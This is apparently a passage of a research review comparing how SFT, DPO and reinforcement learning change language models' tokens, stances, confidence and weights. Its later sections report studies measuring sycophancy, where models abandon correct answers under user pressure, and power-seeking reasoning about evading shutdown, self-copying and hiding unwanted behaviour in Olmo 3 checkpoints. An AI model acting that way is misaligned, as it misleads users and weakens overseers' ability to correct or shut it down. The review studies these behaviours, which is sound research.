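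KL divergence over whole answers does take the early disagreement into account. For a tuned model P and a base model Q, it is the sum of the divergences at each position:

D(P ‖ Q) = Σₜ E[ D(Pₜ ‖ Qₜ) ]

Pₜ and Qₜ are the two models' probabilities for token t after the same earlier text, and E is the average over answers generated by P. Running the base model on the tuned model's text is therefore a sound way to measure this divergence if the answers are randomly sampled from the tuned model. Lin and colleagues always used the most probable token, so their averages only approximate the divergence.

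Early disagreement looks small when researchers average over tokens or count shifted positions. Suppose the tuned model always starts with "Great", the base model gives that word a probability of 0.001, and the two models' predictions are identical after that. The divergence over the whole answer is 6.9 nats. If the answer is 300 tokens long, the average is 0.023 nats per token, and 0.3% of the tokens are shifted.

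These figures don't measure how much a shifted token affects the rest of the response. One shift might only replace "Good" with "Great", while another might lead the model to give an answer instead of a list of questions. To measure the effect, researchers have to insert the token and let the base model continue from there.

### Replacing a tenth of the tokens

*Nudging* (Fei, Razeghi and Singh, 2024) repeated the token-rank test with three base models, Llama-2-70B, Gemma-2-27B and OLMo-7B, on 200 maths problems, 200 exam questions and 200 open-ended requests. The aim was to see whether a base model's probabilities could predict where its choices would differ from those of its tuned version.

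For Llama-2-70B on the maths problems, when the base model's first choice had a probability below 0.1, the tuned model ranked a different token first more than 90% of the time. The base model's first choice had a probability below 0.5 at only 11% of positions, but these included over 80% of the shifted tokens. Tuning therefore changed token rankings mostly where the base model was uncertain about the next token.

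Fei and colleagues then checked whether a small tuned model could supply the missing tokens. The table shows how often the large tuned model's token at a shifted position was among the small model's top three.

| Model family | Maths problems (%) | Exam questions (%) | Open-ended requests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 (7B and 70B) | 82.6 | 65.4 | 69.7 |
| Gemma-2 (2B and 27B) | 87.6 | 58.2 | 59.6 |
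| OLMo (1B and 7B) | 38.0 | 42.7 | 46.9 |

Fei and colleagues conclude that tuned models of different sizes usually make similar choices at these positions. That conclusion is reasonable for Llama-2 and Gemma-2, but the OLMo models' choices matched less than half the time.

In the main experiment, the large base model wrote the answer, but the small tuned model supplied the next token whenever the probability of the base model's first choice fell below a threshold of 0.3 or 0.4. This happened for about 10% of the tokens. The scores below are averages over 11 tests of mathematics, reasoning and knowledge.

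| Model family | Large base model | Small tuned model | Large base model with nudging | Large tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 33.8 | 42.5 | 57.9 | 56.7 |
| Gemma-2 | 12.4 | 55.7 | 70.3 | 74.4 |
| OLMo | 28.9 | 31.3 | 40.8 | 39.2 |

In one example, 39 girls and 4 boys try out for a basketball team and 26 are called back. Asked how many didn't make it, base Llama-2-70B answered 21 without showing any working. With nudging, a smaller chat model started the reply with "Sure, I'd" and later added "So, let's", while the base model filled in the steps and reached the correct answer, 17.

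Fei and colleagues chose the best threshold for each model family, so the scores are slightly inflated. Even so, supplying a tenth of the tokens produced most of the gain from tuning for Gemma-2 and all of it for the other two families. This supports the view that the base models already had much of the ability these tests require. A low share of shifted tokens is also poor evidence of a small change in behaviour, since changing about 10% of the tokens raised Gemma-2's score from 12.4 to 70.3. The study compares base models with finished ones, so it doesn't separate the effects of instruction tuning from those of preference tuning.

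### Two tokens at the start of a response

*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid and colleagues, 2026) found that the change from RLVR was even more concentrated. The study compared the base models Olmo-3-7B and Qwen3-14B with versions trained from them by reinforcement learning, without SFT. It gave each base model and its trained version the same responses to competition mathematics problems, all written by the trained version. The KL divergence between their next-token predictions, measured in both directions, peaked within the first two tokens and stayed small afterwards.

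The training raised Olmo-3-7B's probability of opening with a full stop, a blank line and the word "Okay" from 0.14 to 0.65. For Qwen3-14B, the probability of opening with "Alright" rose from 0.04 to 0.58.

Wang and colleagues added these openings to the base models' responses without changing the weights. Olmo-3-7B's accuracy on the problems rose from 42% to 78%, slightly above the 75% of the version trained with reinforcement learning. Qwen3-14B's rose from 72% to 87%, also about the level of its trained version.

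The size of the shift is a poor indicator of this effect. If all other openings count as a single alternative, the rise in probability from 0.14 to 0.65 has a KL divergence of 0.68 nats. Olmo-3-7B wrote about 6,700 tokens on average after this opening, so the shift adds only about 0.0001 nats per token.

The opening also made responses longer, but length alone doesn't explain the gain. Some other openings produced responses about twice as long as this one did, but with lower accuracy than the base model had with no added opening. Position also mattered in a separate test, where inserting "Okay" at the first or second paragraph raised accuracy from 38% to between 69% and 71%, while inserting it at any of the third to sixth paragraphs lowered accuracy to between 23% and 30%.

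"Okay" probably works because of the text the base model learned from. It opens 83% of the synthetic reasoning examples in Olmo-3-7B's midtraining data. Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a smaller version of that data and retrained the model. When they started its responses with "Chicken", its accuracy was 37.2%, compared with 2.4% for a model trained on the unedited data and given the same opening. Reinforcement learning made a useful opening common, but the link between that opening and careful reasoning came from earlier training.

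These results don't measure how much preference tuning changes a model after instruction tuning, because the models had no instruction tuning and the reward came from checking answers instead of from preferences. In an ordinary pipeline, SFT might already have made the useful opening common, leaving less for later training to change at the start of a response. Preference tuning could also change other parts of the response more, since people compare whole answers and may care about how they end.

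### Shifted tokens after SFT and after GRPO

*The Imitation Game* (Zhang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) used the token-rank test to compare SFT with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that samples several answers to each problem and makes the better ones more likely. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the GRPO training was RLVR, not preference tuning. Both methods used problems derived from programming contests, and SFT also used other mathematics data.

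| Training | Unshifted (%) | Marginal (%) | Shifted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 78.9 | 15.6 | 5.5 |
| GRPO | 95.1 | 4.8 | 0.2 |

SFT shifted more than 25 times as many tokens as GRPO. The tokens shifted after SFT included many words from the training problems, such as "requested" and "allowed". After GRPO, they were more often words used in calculation, such as "count" and "sum".

Zhang and colleagues appear to have applied SFT and GRPO separately to models that had already had instruction tuning or similar training. The table therefore compares two ways of training an already tuned model further, and doesn't cover the change from base model to assistant. For this reason, it does not directly support the claim that the first stage of an ordinary pipeline changes a model much more than the later stages do.

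The settings also favoured a larger shift from SFT, which had five times GRPO's learning rate and ran for about 1,500 steps, compared with 190 for GRPO. Another likely reason for the gap is that GRPO trains on answers the model has just written, which consist mostly of tokens to which it already gave high probability. SFT trains on text from other sources and raises the probability of every token in it, including incidental choices of phrasing. RLHF also trains on the model's own answers, so it may shift few tokens for the same reason. DPO often uses answers from other models, so the GRPO result is weaker evidence about DPO.

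GRPO shifted fewer tokens than SFT but often improved the scores more. For the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, SFT raised the average mathematics score by 0.8 points and GRPO raised it by 4.8. On general reasoning, SFT raised the average by 2.7 points and GRPO by 3.8. The 8-billion-parameter model also gained more from GRPO on both averages.

The SFT row also gives a reason to doubt the usual reading of the 2023 result. A further round of SFT on a model that could already follow instructions left 78.9% of tokens unshifted, almost the same as the 77.7% for all of Llama-2-Chat's post-training. The models and prompts differ, so the match may be a coincidence. But only Llama-2-Chat's training had to turn a model that continues documents into an assistant, and the share of unshifted tokens apparently doesn't reflect that difference.

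### The missing comparison between SFT and DPO

Nobody appears to have published a token-rank test or a KL comparison between the SFT and DPO checkpoints of OLMo or Tülu 3. This is surprising, because the models are public and neither measurement requires training. For now, next-token evidence about preference tuning is indirect and comes from separately trained models or from reinforcement learning with checkable rewards.

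A useful version of the test would give the same requests to the base, SFT and DPO models, then compute each model's next-token probabilities on every answer. Researchers could report the shifts from base to SFT and from SFT to DPO on the same text. They should use sampled answers and report KL divergence in both directions, for whole answers as well as per token. Both directions matter because DPO can lower the probability of answers that the SFT model often gave. If the DPO model rarely writes those answers, a test on its text alone will give that change little weight.

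The researchers should also let each model write freely after the same opening. If the SFT and DPO models' answers have little in common without a shared opening but become similar with one, preference tuning has mainly changed how answers start. If the answers still differ, it has also changed how the model continues. The SFT and DPO models can use the same chat template, so comparing them avoids having to decide how to prompt a base model.

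## Size measured by values and habits

Win rates and token counts mostly don't capture differences in values and habits. Two answers can be equally clear and helpful but take opposite sides on immigration. Models that know the same facts can also differ in how easily they give way when a user objects. Researchers find these differences by putting the same questions to successive checkpoints and counting how often each one takes a side, gives in or states something false with confidence.

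Researchers have measured stances and confident errors in base models, but the studies of sycophancy and power-seeking start from the instruction-tuned checkpoint. Those studies can show whether preference tuning changed a habit a lot, but not whether instruction tuning changed it more.

### Stances on contested questions

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) traced how a model's stances change during SFT and preference tuning. They selected 550 questions from PRISM, a collection of prompts by people in 75 countries, with 50 questions on each of 11 topics such as abortion, immigration and the death penalty. One question is whether we should "close the gates and stop immigration". Each checkpoint answered every question five times.

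GPT-4o then read each answer and gave a probability to each of three labels: support for the topic, neutral, or opposition. An answer that rejects closing the gates therefore counts as support for immigration. The model's stance on a topic is the average of these probabilities over its answers, and a drift is the change in one of the three averages between two checkpoints. If support for immigration rises from 0.30 to 0.45, the drift is +0.15. The labels seem reliable, since two of the researchers agreed with 92% of a sample of 100, and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the same label as GPT-4o for 93% of 25,000 answers.

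The base models were Llama-3 (3 and 8 billion parameters) and Qwen-3 (4 and 8 billion). Bhatia and colleagues added the word "Response:" after each question, which makes a base model more likely to answer the question than to continue it. The first change they measured is therefore mostly a change in what the answers say.

The SFT data came from either WildChat, which has about 256,000 training examples from real conversations with GPT-3.5, or Alpaca, which has about 47,000 synthetic examples of ordinary tasks. Preference tuning was then done in three ways: PPO, the usual RLHF algorithm; DPO; and SimPO, a variant of DPO that doesn't compare the model with the SFT checkpoint. The preference data came from UltraFeedback, a popular set of about 61,000 response pairs based on ratings for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty.

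The table shows the drifts for the 3-billion-parameter Llama-3 on three topics.

| Training | Abortion: support | Abortion: neutral | Immigration: support | Immigration: neutral | Climate action: support | Climate action: neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on WildChat | −0.30 | +0.73 | −0.12 | +0.38 | −0.03 | +0.25 |
| SFT on Alpaca | +0.15 | +0.10 | +0.15 | +0.01 | +0.10 | 0.00 |
| PPO after SFT | +0.05 | −0.05 | +0.11 | −0.10 | +0.20 | −0.18 |
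| DPO after SFT | +0.07 | −0.13 | +0.02 | −0.12 | +0.01 | −0.10 |
| SimPO after SFT | +0.11 | −0.10 | +0.18 | −0.17 | +0.27 | −0.24 |

SFT on WildChat quickly made the model much more neutral. On immigration, the neutral probability rose by 0.38 and came close to its peak after about 9% of training. Bhatia and colleagues saved their first checkpoint at roughly that point, so most of the shift may have happened even sooner. SFT on Alpaca hardly changed neutrality on immigration but raised support by 0.15. Across all 11 topics, the neutral probability rose by an average of 0.41 with WildChat and 0.02 with Alpaca.

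Sample answers from the 4-billion-parameter Qwen-3 illustrate the difference. Asked about closing the gates to immigrants, the base model argued against it and praised the diversity that immigrants bring. After SFT on WildChat, the model said that as an AI it had no personal opinions, then set out both sides. After SFT on Alpaca, it again argued against closing the gates.

Bhatia and colleagues trace the neutral answers to GPT-3.5, which tended to avoid taking sides. GPT-3.5, the model behind the early ChatGPT, had been through RLHF, so part of what looks like an effect of SFT may come from another model's preference tuning, as with Vicuna.

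### Whether the later drift is minimal

Bhatia and colleagues conclude that SFT sets a model's values and that preference tuning on popular datasets then causes "minimal to no value drift". Their table of preference-tuning results doesn't name the model, but the surrounding text suggests it is the 3-billion-parameter Llama-3 after SFT on WildChat. If so, the preference tuning in the last three rows above started from the model in the first row, and the changes from SFT and preference tuning can be compared topic by topic.

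"Minimal" is a fair description of preference tuning's effect on abortion stances. SFT on WildChat raised the probability of a neutral stance by 0.73, and none of the three preference-tuning methods then changed the probability of any stance by more than 0.13. On immigration, the largest shift from preference tuning was just under half the size of the shift from SFT.

The description doesn't fit the results on climate action, where SimPO raised support by 0.27 and PPO raised it by 0.20. Both figures are larger than the 0.15 rise on immigration that Bhatia and colleagues cite as an effect of SFT on Alpaca. SimPO's drift is also larger than any that Alpaca produced in this model across the 11 topics.

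SimPO also reversed nearly all of the neutrality that SFT on WildChat had added on climate action, and moved the model towards support. Unlike KL divergences, drifts can be added together. Over both stages, they sum to an increase over the base model of 0.01 in neutral probability and 0.24 in support.

All three methods lowered neutrality on all three topics, which suggests a real tendency, although a drift of a few hundredths on any one topic could be noise with only 50 questions per topic. People and models that rate answers may prefer answers that engage with the question over those that start by disclaiming any opinion.

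SFT on WildChat still made the larger change overall, but the effect of SFT depended heavily on the dataset. If SFT on Alpaca were compared with SimPO's climate result, preference tuning would have the larger effect.

### The value gap

Bhatia and colleagues attribute the small drifts to a small value gap in the preference data, which is their term for the difference in stance between the preferred and rejected answers in a pair. The two answers usually take similar stances and differ more in style or tone. If both support immigration, DPO can lower its loss without making support any more or less likely, because what the answers share cancels out.

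To test this explanation, they built a dataset with a wide value gap. They took prompts on the 11 topics from two existing preference datasets and had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct write two answers to each, one supporting a value and one opposing it, which gave 9,453 pairs. They made two versions of the data, one with the supporting answer as the preferred one and the other with the opposing answer.

The table shows how much the probability of the preferred stance rose, averaged over the 11 topics, when training started from a 3-billion-parameter Llama-3 that had already undergone SFT on WildChat.

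| Method | Pairs that favour support | Pairs that favour opposition |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| DPO | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| SimPO | 0.17 | 0.01 |

With DPO, the second change was about as large as the 0.41 average rise in neutrality from SFT on WildChat. It was larger on abortion, where the probability of opposition rose by 0.90 when the preference pairs favoured opposition, and the probability of support rose by 0.84 when they favoured support. Preference tuning can therefore override the stance SFT gave a model. Dierking and colleagues likewise found that DPO could move nearly all of a model's neutral answers to one end of a cultural value.

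The comparison favours DPO, because every pair in the synthetic data concerned one of the tested topics, while most of WildChat was unrelated to them. The experiment shows how much preference tuning can change a model, but the UltraFeedback results are a better guide to its usual effect.

Bhatia and colleagues also say that DPO can more easily strengthen a stance the SFT model already takes than create a new one. In the 4-billion-parameter Qwen-3, support rose by an average of 0.44 and opposition by 0.23, which fits this claim. The Llama results don't fit it, because opposition rose slightly more than support.

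The differences between the three methods are harder to interpret. Bhatia and colleagues attribute PPO's stability to its KL penalty, and weakening the penalty did allow larger drifts. However, they ran DPO at 20 times the learning rate of PPO and SimPO, which may explain some of DPO's apparent power. The high learning rate also makes DPO's small drifts on UltraFeedback better evidence for the value gap, since weak training can't easily explain them.

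### SFT, DPO and GRPO on the same opinions

SFT and preference tuning normally use different data, so a difference between their effects may come from the data or from the method. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, controlled the opinions in the data at each stage. They used multiple-choice survey questions on which the majorities of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different answers. For each pair of groups, they built 11 training sets, in which the share of examples with one group's answers ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points.

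The experiments started from the base models Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B-Base and OLMo-2-7B. Training always began with SFT, because the models first had to learn to reply with an option number. Some models had no further training, while others went on to DPO, GRPO, or both in either order. GRPO learns from scored samples, so its results are weak evidence about preference tuning on pairs.

Liu and colleagues measured a model's leaning with an agreement score:

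Agreement = n₁ / (n₁ + n₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of questions on which the model gives the first and the second group's majority answer. A score of 0.5 means the model matches both groups equally often. Suppose 70% of the training examples give the Democratic answer, and after training the model gives the Democratic answer to 90 questions and the Republican answer to 10. Its agreement score is 0.9, so training has amplified the imbalance in the data by 0.2.

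When the models answered directly, all five paths amplified the imbalance on questions that the training data covered. SFT alone and the two paths ending in DPO amplified it most, and the paths ending in GRPO amplified it least. When the models reasoned before answering, their agreement scores stayed close to the proportions in the data. On questions outside the training data, the models' answers shifted in the same direction but less.

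In most of these runs, every stage before the last used balanced data, so the model started the last stage with no strong leaning. DPO was about as good as SFT at giving such a model an opinion, but the methods differed more when the model already had one.

Liu and colleagues used SFT to train 11 versions of Llama-3.1-8B, whose agreement with Democratic answers ranged from 0.00 to 0.99. They then tried to move each version's agreement to 0.5. A second round of SFT did this for every version when the data was roughly balanced (40% to 60% Democratic answers). DPO on balanced data left each version close to where it had started. DPO neutralised an extreme leaning only when a clear majority of the examples gave the opposing group's answers.

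The two loss functions explain why. SFT's loss is lowest when the model gives each answer as often as the examples do, whatever it did before. DPO's loss measures change from the SFT model. Suppose each question has a Democratic answer D and a Republican answer R, and a share q of the pairs prefer D. The DPO loss is lowest when

π(D) / π(R) = [π_SFT(D) / π_SFT(R)] · [q / (1 − q)]^(1/β)

With balanced pairs, q is 0.5 and the last factor is 1, so the best DPO model keeps the SFT model's leaning exactly. If the SFT model gives D 99 times as often as R, R must be the preferred response in 61% of pairs to reach even odds when β = 0.1, and in 91% when β = 0.5. An SFT model's leaning can therefore remain after DPO even when many of the preference pairs go against it.

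GRPO preserved the starting opinion even more strongly. For some versions, no mixture of opinions in the final GRPO stage restored a score of 0.5. In GRPO, a model learns from differences in reward among its own samples, so it learns little from a question it always answers the same way.

The order of training may also affect how stable a model's opinions are. Liu and colleagues compared Llama models that all favoured Republican answers after SFT and a second training stage. They applied five interventions, three while the model was answering and two that altered its weights. If SFT had left the model neutral, the interventions flipped between 2% and 36% of its answers, depending on which was used. If SFT had already made it favour Republican answers, they flipped between 0% and 20%. Opinions from SFT thus look more stable than those learned later, although the more stable models may have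 been trained on more Republican answers in total.

These results support the claim that SFT is better than DPO at replacing an existing opinion. They don't show that SFT always makes the larger change. When balanced SFT is followed by DPO on one-sided pairs, the SFT stage produces a small change and the DPO stage a large one. Multiple-choice surveys are also a narrow test, because it is easier to train a model to pick an option number than to argue a position over several paragraphs.

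### Sycophancy after DPO

Some habits appear mainly during preference tuning. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, studied how often a model abandons a correct answer under pressure. The model first answers a multiple-choice question from MMLU. The user then objects, for example by telling the model it is wrong and should acknowledge the mistake. Switching from a correct answer to a wrong one counts as sycophantic agreement.

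The test used 1,000 questions that every model in the study answered correctly at first, so differences in knowledge can't explain the results. Blank and colleagues tried 11 objections of varying force and averaged the rates at which each model dropped its correct answer. Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter Instruct model did so 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO, and the rate stayed about the same after RLVR.

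The preference data contained no examples that taught the model to give in to users. Only 4% of the pairs came from conversations with more than one turn. In 11 of those pairs, the user corrected a fact, usually by asking the model to add something it had missed, and both the preferred and the rejected answer complied.

Blank and colleagues traced the cause to the models that wrote the answers. In about half the pairs, which came from delta learning, Qwen3 32B wrote the preferred answers and Qwen3 0.6B wrote the rejected ones. In the same test, Qwen3 32B gave in 22.5 times as often as Qwen3 0.6B. DPO reinforces the differences between the two models' answers, and those differences apparently include faint traces of how each model behaves in other situations.

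The clearest evidence comes from two DPO runs that used the same prompts and answers but opposite preference labels. Training on the original delta-learning pairs alone produced a sycophancy rate of 35%. With the labels reversed, so that the smaller model's answers were preferred, the rate was 0.6%, well below the SFT checkpoint's.

Blank and colleagues also trained 15 models on answers from different pairs of writers. They predicted each model's sycophancy from

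ln( s_C / s_R )

Here s_C is how often the writer of the preferred answers gave in under pressure, and s_R is the same rate for the writer of the rejected answers. The log-ratio of these rates, which matches the form of DPO's reward, explained 76% of the variation in how often the trained models gave in. Six other methods that learn by contrasting good and bad answers raised sycophancy to at least DPO's level. SFT on the preferred answers alone raised it less than half as much as DPO did.

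The examples responsible for sycophancy seem to be spread thinly through the data. Removing up to 60,000 of the roughly 260,000 pairs hardly changed sycophancy, although the method used to find the responsible examples had worked for other behaviours.

This complicates the idea of a value gap. Bhatia and colleagues found little difference between the stances expressed in paired answers. The paired answers in Olmo 3's data were also similar on the habit in question, yet the habit more than doubled. Reading the pairs is therefore not enough to predict how DPO will change a model, and comparing the models that wrote the answers may help more. Similarly, Liu and colleagues found that in distillation, where a student model learns from a teacher model's outputs, students picked up their teachers' opinions from data that contained no opinion questions.

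DPO doesn't always increase sycophancy. In the official 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3, sycophancy fell slightly between the SFT and DPO checkpoints. A varied pool of models wrote the answers in that model's preference pairs, and a GPT model judged them. When Blank and colleagues repeated the DPO stage on the same prompts, but with the two Qwen models writing the answers, sycophancy more than doubled. Whether DPO had a large effect or almost none depended on which models the developers chose to write the answers.

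### Confident errors

A wrong answer does less harm if the model is visibly unsure of it, because software can flag the answer for checking. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, measured how often models are wrong and nearly certain. They put 22,267 factual questions to five base models and their instruct versions. Their measure of confidence is the geometric mean of the probabilities of an answer's T tokens:

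p̄ = exp( (1/T) · Σₜ ln p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) )

An answer with p̄ of at least 0.95 counts as confident. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the reported counts.

| Model | Confident errors, base | Confident errors, instruct | Confident answers that were wrong, base | Confident answers that were wrong, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 | 1,366 | 3.9% | 24.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 1,768 | 2.6% | 25.6% |
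| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 38 | 596 | 2.6% | 10.7% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 | 560 | 3.2% | 10.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 | 2,061 | 3.7% | 23.5% |

Confident errors became 10 to 35 times as common, partly because the instruct models were confident more often, including when they were right. The share of confident answers that were wrong became 3 to 10 times as high, which is still a large loss of reliability.

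The measure can exaggerate the change when answers differ in length. Suppose a model answers with only a two-token name and gives each token a probability of 0.6, so p̄ is 0.6. If the name instead appears in a 20-token sentence whose other tokens are all certain, p̄ is 0.95, and the answer counts as confident even though the model is no surer of the name. A model that replies in full sentences could therefore appear more certain than a base model that gives only the name.

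Huang and colleagues partly addressed this by giving instruct models the same bare prompts as the base models, without the chat template. For Mistral-7B, confident errors fell from 1,630 with the template to 864 without it, compared with 63 for the base model. For LLaMA-3-8B, they fell from 637 to 108, compared with 18 for the base model. Huang and colleagues conclude that the changed weights account for most of the overconfidence, but their counts don't support this. Without the template, the LLaMA model kept only 15% of the increase over its base model, and Mistral kept 51%. The template has this effect only because post-training gave it a meaning, so the whole increase still results from post-training, but its measured size depends on the prompt.

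The exact ratios are also uncertain. In the main comparison, the Qwen3-8B base model made 50 confident errors and the instruct model made 1,768, a 35-fold increase. In the template test, they made 92 and 924, a 10-fold increase.

Comparing base and instruct models doesn't separate the effects of the two stages. Huang and colleagues also followed models built on LLaMA-3.1-8B from the base through SFT, DPO and RLVR. They report that SFT reduces the entropy of the first token, leaving fewer plausible ways to begin an answer. Preference tuning then widens the gap between the top token and the alternatives, which pushes some wrong answers past the confidence threshold.

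DPO's loss gives a reason to expect this, since it keeps falling as the gap between the preferred and the rejected answer grows, whether or not the model knows the answer. Huang and colleagues tested a version of DPO that limits the gap when the model is uncertain. After several passes through the data, it gave Mistral-7B up to 35% fewer confident errors than standard DPO, a reduction of 850, which implies a drop from about 2,400 to about 1,560. The size of the second change again depends on a training choice, but most of the confident errors remained even with the limit.

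### Power-seeking answers in Olmo 3

There is much less evidence on power-seeking. Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different goals will tend to pursue the same means, such as avoiding shutdown or acquiring resources. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) tested 16 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think for signs of it, using a benchmark of 76 tasks on topics such as evading shutdown, making copies of itself and hiding unwanted behaviour. GPT-4o judged whether each response expressed this kind of reasoning.

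| Checkpoint | Responses with power-seeking reasoning (%) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 25.0 | 15.8 to 35.5 |
| DPO | 38.2 | 27.6 to 48.7 |
| RLVR, step 200 | 46.1 | 34.2 to 57.9 |
| RLVR, step 800 | 22.4 | 13.2 to 31.6 |
| RLVR, final | 11.8 | 5.3 to 19.7 |

The 13-point rise at DPO is weak evidence that DPO increased power-seeking reasoning, because it rests on few responses. Between the SFT and DPO checkpoints, 18 tasks switched from no power-seeking reasoning to some, and 8 switched the other way. If DPO had no effect, each switch would be equally likely to go in either direction, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 8% of the time (exact McNemar test).

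The evidence for a fall below the SFT level is somewhat stronger. By the end of RLVR, the model no longer showed power-seeking reasoning on 13 tasks where it had done so after SFT, and newly showed it on only 3. A split this uneven would occur by chance about 2% of the time. The peak at step 200 deserves less weight, because it is the highest of many checkpoints and the two judges' ratings differed most there. Ratings from Gemini 2.0 Flash, the second judge, matched GPT-4o's on 69% of responses on average but on only 55% at step 200.

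Alparslan and colleagues also limited each response to 1,024 tokens. A model that reasons at length may not finish within that limit, so some judgements may concern its reasoning rather than its final answer. If the model's reasoning became longer or more cautious during RLVR, the score could fall without a matching change in what the model finally says or does.

Despite these doubts, the checkpoints show why comparing only the SFT model with the finished one can mislead. The score rose by 13 points at DPO, then fell to 13 points below the SFT model's score in the finished model. Preliminary results for the 32-billion-parameter version show a similar overall fall, from 35.5% after SFT to 22.4% after RLVR, but they include no DPO checkpoint.

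## Size measured inside the network

The differences in behaviour described so far all come from changes to a model's weights. Researchers can measure those changes without prompts or judges by counting the weights a training stage alters and measuring how much each one changes. They can also train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts one piece of information from the model's activations (the numbers the network computes as it processes a text). SFT appears to change the model much more than DPO on both measures. But the number of altered weights depends heavily on training settings, and a small change in the weights can have a large effect on behaviour.

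### How many weights each stage changes

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared public checkpoints from before and after a training stage. They measured update sparsity, the share of weights that stay the same:

sparsity = 1 − (number of changed weights) / (total number of weights)

SFT left only 6% to 15% of the weights unchanged, counting a weight as unchanged if it moved by no more than 0.00001. The table gives the figures for other stages, which Mukherjee and colleagues group as reinforcement learning (RL), although DPO and several of the other methods learn from fixed data.

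| Model after training | Method | Weights unchanged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | DPO | 81.4 |
| Tülu 3 70B | DPO | 95.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | SimPO | 86.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | KTO (answers marked good or bad) | 81.2 |
| Eurus 7B | KTO | 96.0 |
| Mistral 7B | ORPO (SFT and preferences in one stage) | 76.9 |
| Mistral 7B, for mathematics | PPO | 80.8 |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | GRPO | 68.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | GRPO | 86.0 |
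| Eurus 2 7B | PRIME (scores for reasoning steps) | 77.0 |

DPO changed less than a fifth of the weights in the smaller Tülu 3 model and less than a twentieth in the larger one. The changes were spread fairly evenly across the layers, except for the normalisation layers, which hardly changed.

Although few weights changed, the updates were nearly full-rank. The rank of an update to a weight matrix is the number of independent directions in which it can alter the matrix's output. In a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, the diagonal holds only 0.02% of the 16.8 million weights. But changing each diagonal weight alters a different output, so an update to the diagonal alone can have the maximum rank of 4,096. LoRA, by contrast, can change every weight in the matrix with an update of rank 1.

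The DPO updates to Tülu 3 8B had on average 99.8% of the maximum rank, so they were not confined to a few directions. Random changes to a fifth of a matrix's entries would almost always have full rank too, so the high rank is not evidence that DPO selected a special set of weights.

Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the sparsity mainly to the training data. They argue that a model needs little adjustment to learn from text to which it already assigns high probability. When they used SFT to train a model on its own correct answers, 91.2% of the weights stayed the same. DPO left only about 7% unchanged in models that had not first been trained with SFT on similar data. The KL penalty made little difference to GRPO, which left 69.8% of the weights unchanged with it and 68.8% without it.

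The ORPO result is hard to reconcile with this explanation. ORPO trained a base model to imitate preferred answers, which should have been fairly unfamiliar text, yet 76.9% of the weights stayed the same. Another possible cause is the learning rate, which Mukherjee and colleagues did not investigate.

### Learning rates and rounding

SFT usually uses a much higher learning rate than the later stages. *WildTrace* (Zhang, Liu and Wei, 2026) replicated Olmo 3's post-training with a learning rate of 8 × 10⁻⁵ for SFT and 1 × 10⁻⁶ for both DPO and RL. *AuroraRL* (2026) also gives 10⁻⁶ as the typical order of magnitude for alignment training, a hundredth of the rate common in pretraining.

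SFT in the replication also ran for longer. It made two passes through 2.15 million examples, while DPO made one pass through 260,000 pairs. At 32 examples per step, that is about 134,000 steps for SFT and 8,100 for DPO. Adam, the usual training algorithm, moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at each step. If each stage kept its learning rate constant and every step moved a weight in the same direction, SFT could move it about 1,300 times as far as DPO. Many steps cancel out in practice, but SFT still had much more room to change the weights.

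Low-precision storage then hides many of the smaller changes. Developers usually store and run models in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, estimate that a change must exceed about 1/256 of a weight's size to alter its stored value. For a weight of 0.02, the threshold is about 0.00008. One step at the replication's SFT learning rate is just large enough, while at the DPO rate it takes about 80 steps in the same direction. Training software normally keeps a more precise 32-bit copy in which small steps can add up, but the weight stored in a bfloat16 checkpoint stays the same until their total crosses the threshold.

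Miahi and Belilovsky trained five models with GRPO at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶. At each step, about 99% of the weights received a non-zero gradient, but about 99% of the bfloat16 values stayed the same. This undermines Mukherjee and colleagues' conclusion that about 70% of the weights stayed untouched throughout their PRIME run, because those weights may have moved by amounts too small to detect.

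Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, also object to the fixed tolerance of 0.00001. Neighbouring bfloat16 values are closer together for small weights, so a real change to a weight below about 0.002 can fall within the tolerance and be missed. They counted a weight as unchanged only if its stored value was identical. SFT then left 0.6% to 18.8% of weights unchanged, and RLVR left 36% to 92%. In two cases, both methods started from the same base model. On Qwen3-8B, SFT left 0.6% of weights unchanged and RLVR left 79.9%. On Qwen3-14B, the figures were 18.8% and 68.3%.

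The gap between SFT and RLVR therefore remains with a better count, but it depends on the settings. When Zhu et al. raised the learning rate for RLVR, most of the sparsity disappeared. Zhu et al. and Miahi and Belilovsky also cite a study by Shenfeld et al. (2025) in which the sparsity mostly or entirely disappeared with 32-bit numbers.

The length of training also affects how many weights change. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that sparsity falls as RLVR continues. When Mukherjee and colleagues ran DPO themselves on the Tülu 3 8B SFT checkpoint, 63.3% of the weights stayed unchanged, compared with 81.4% in the official DPO model. Their run changed almost twice as large a share of the weights, with the same starting model and method.

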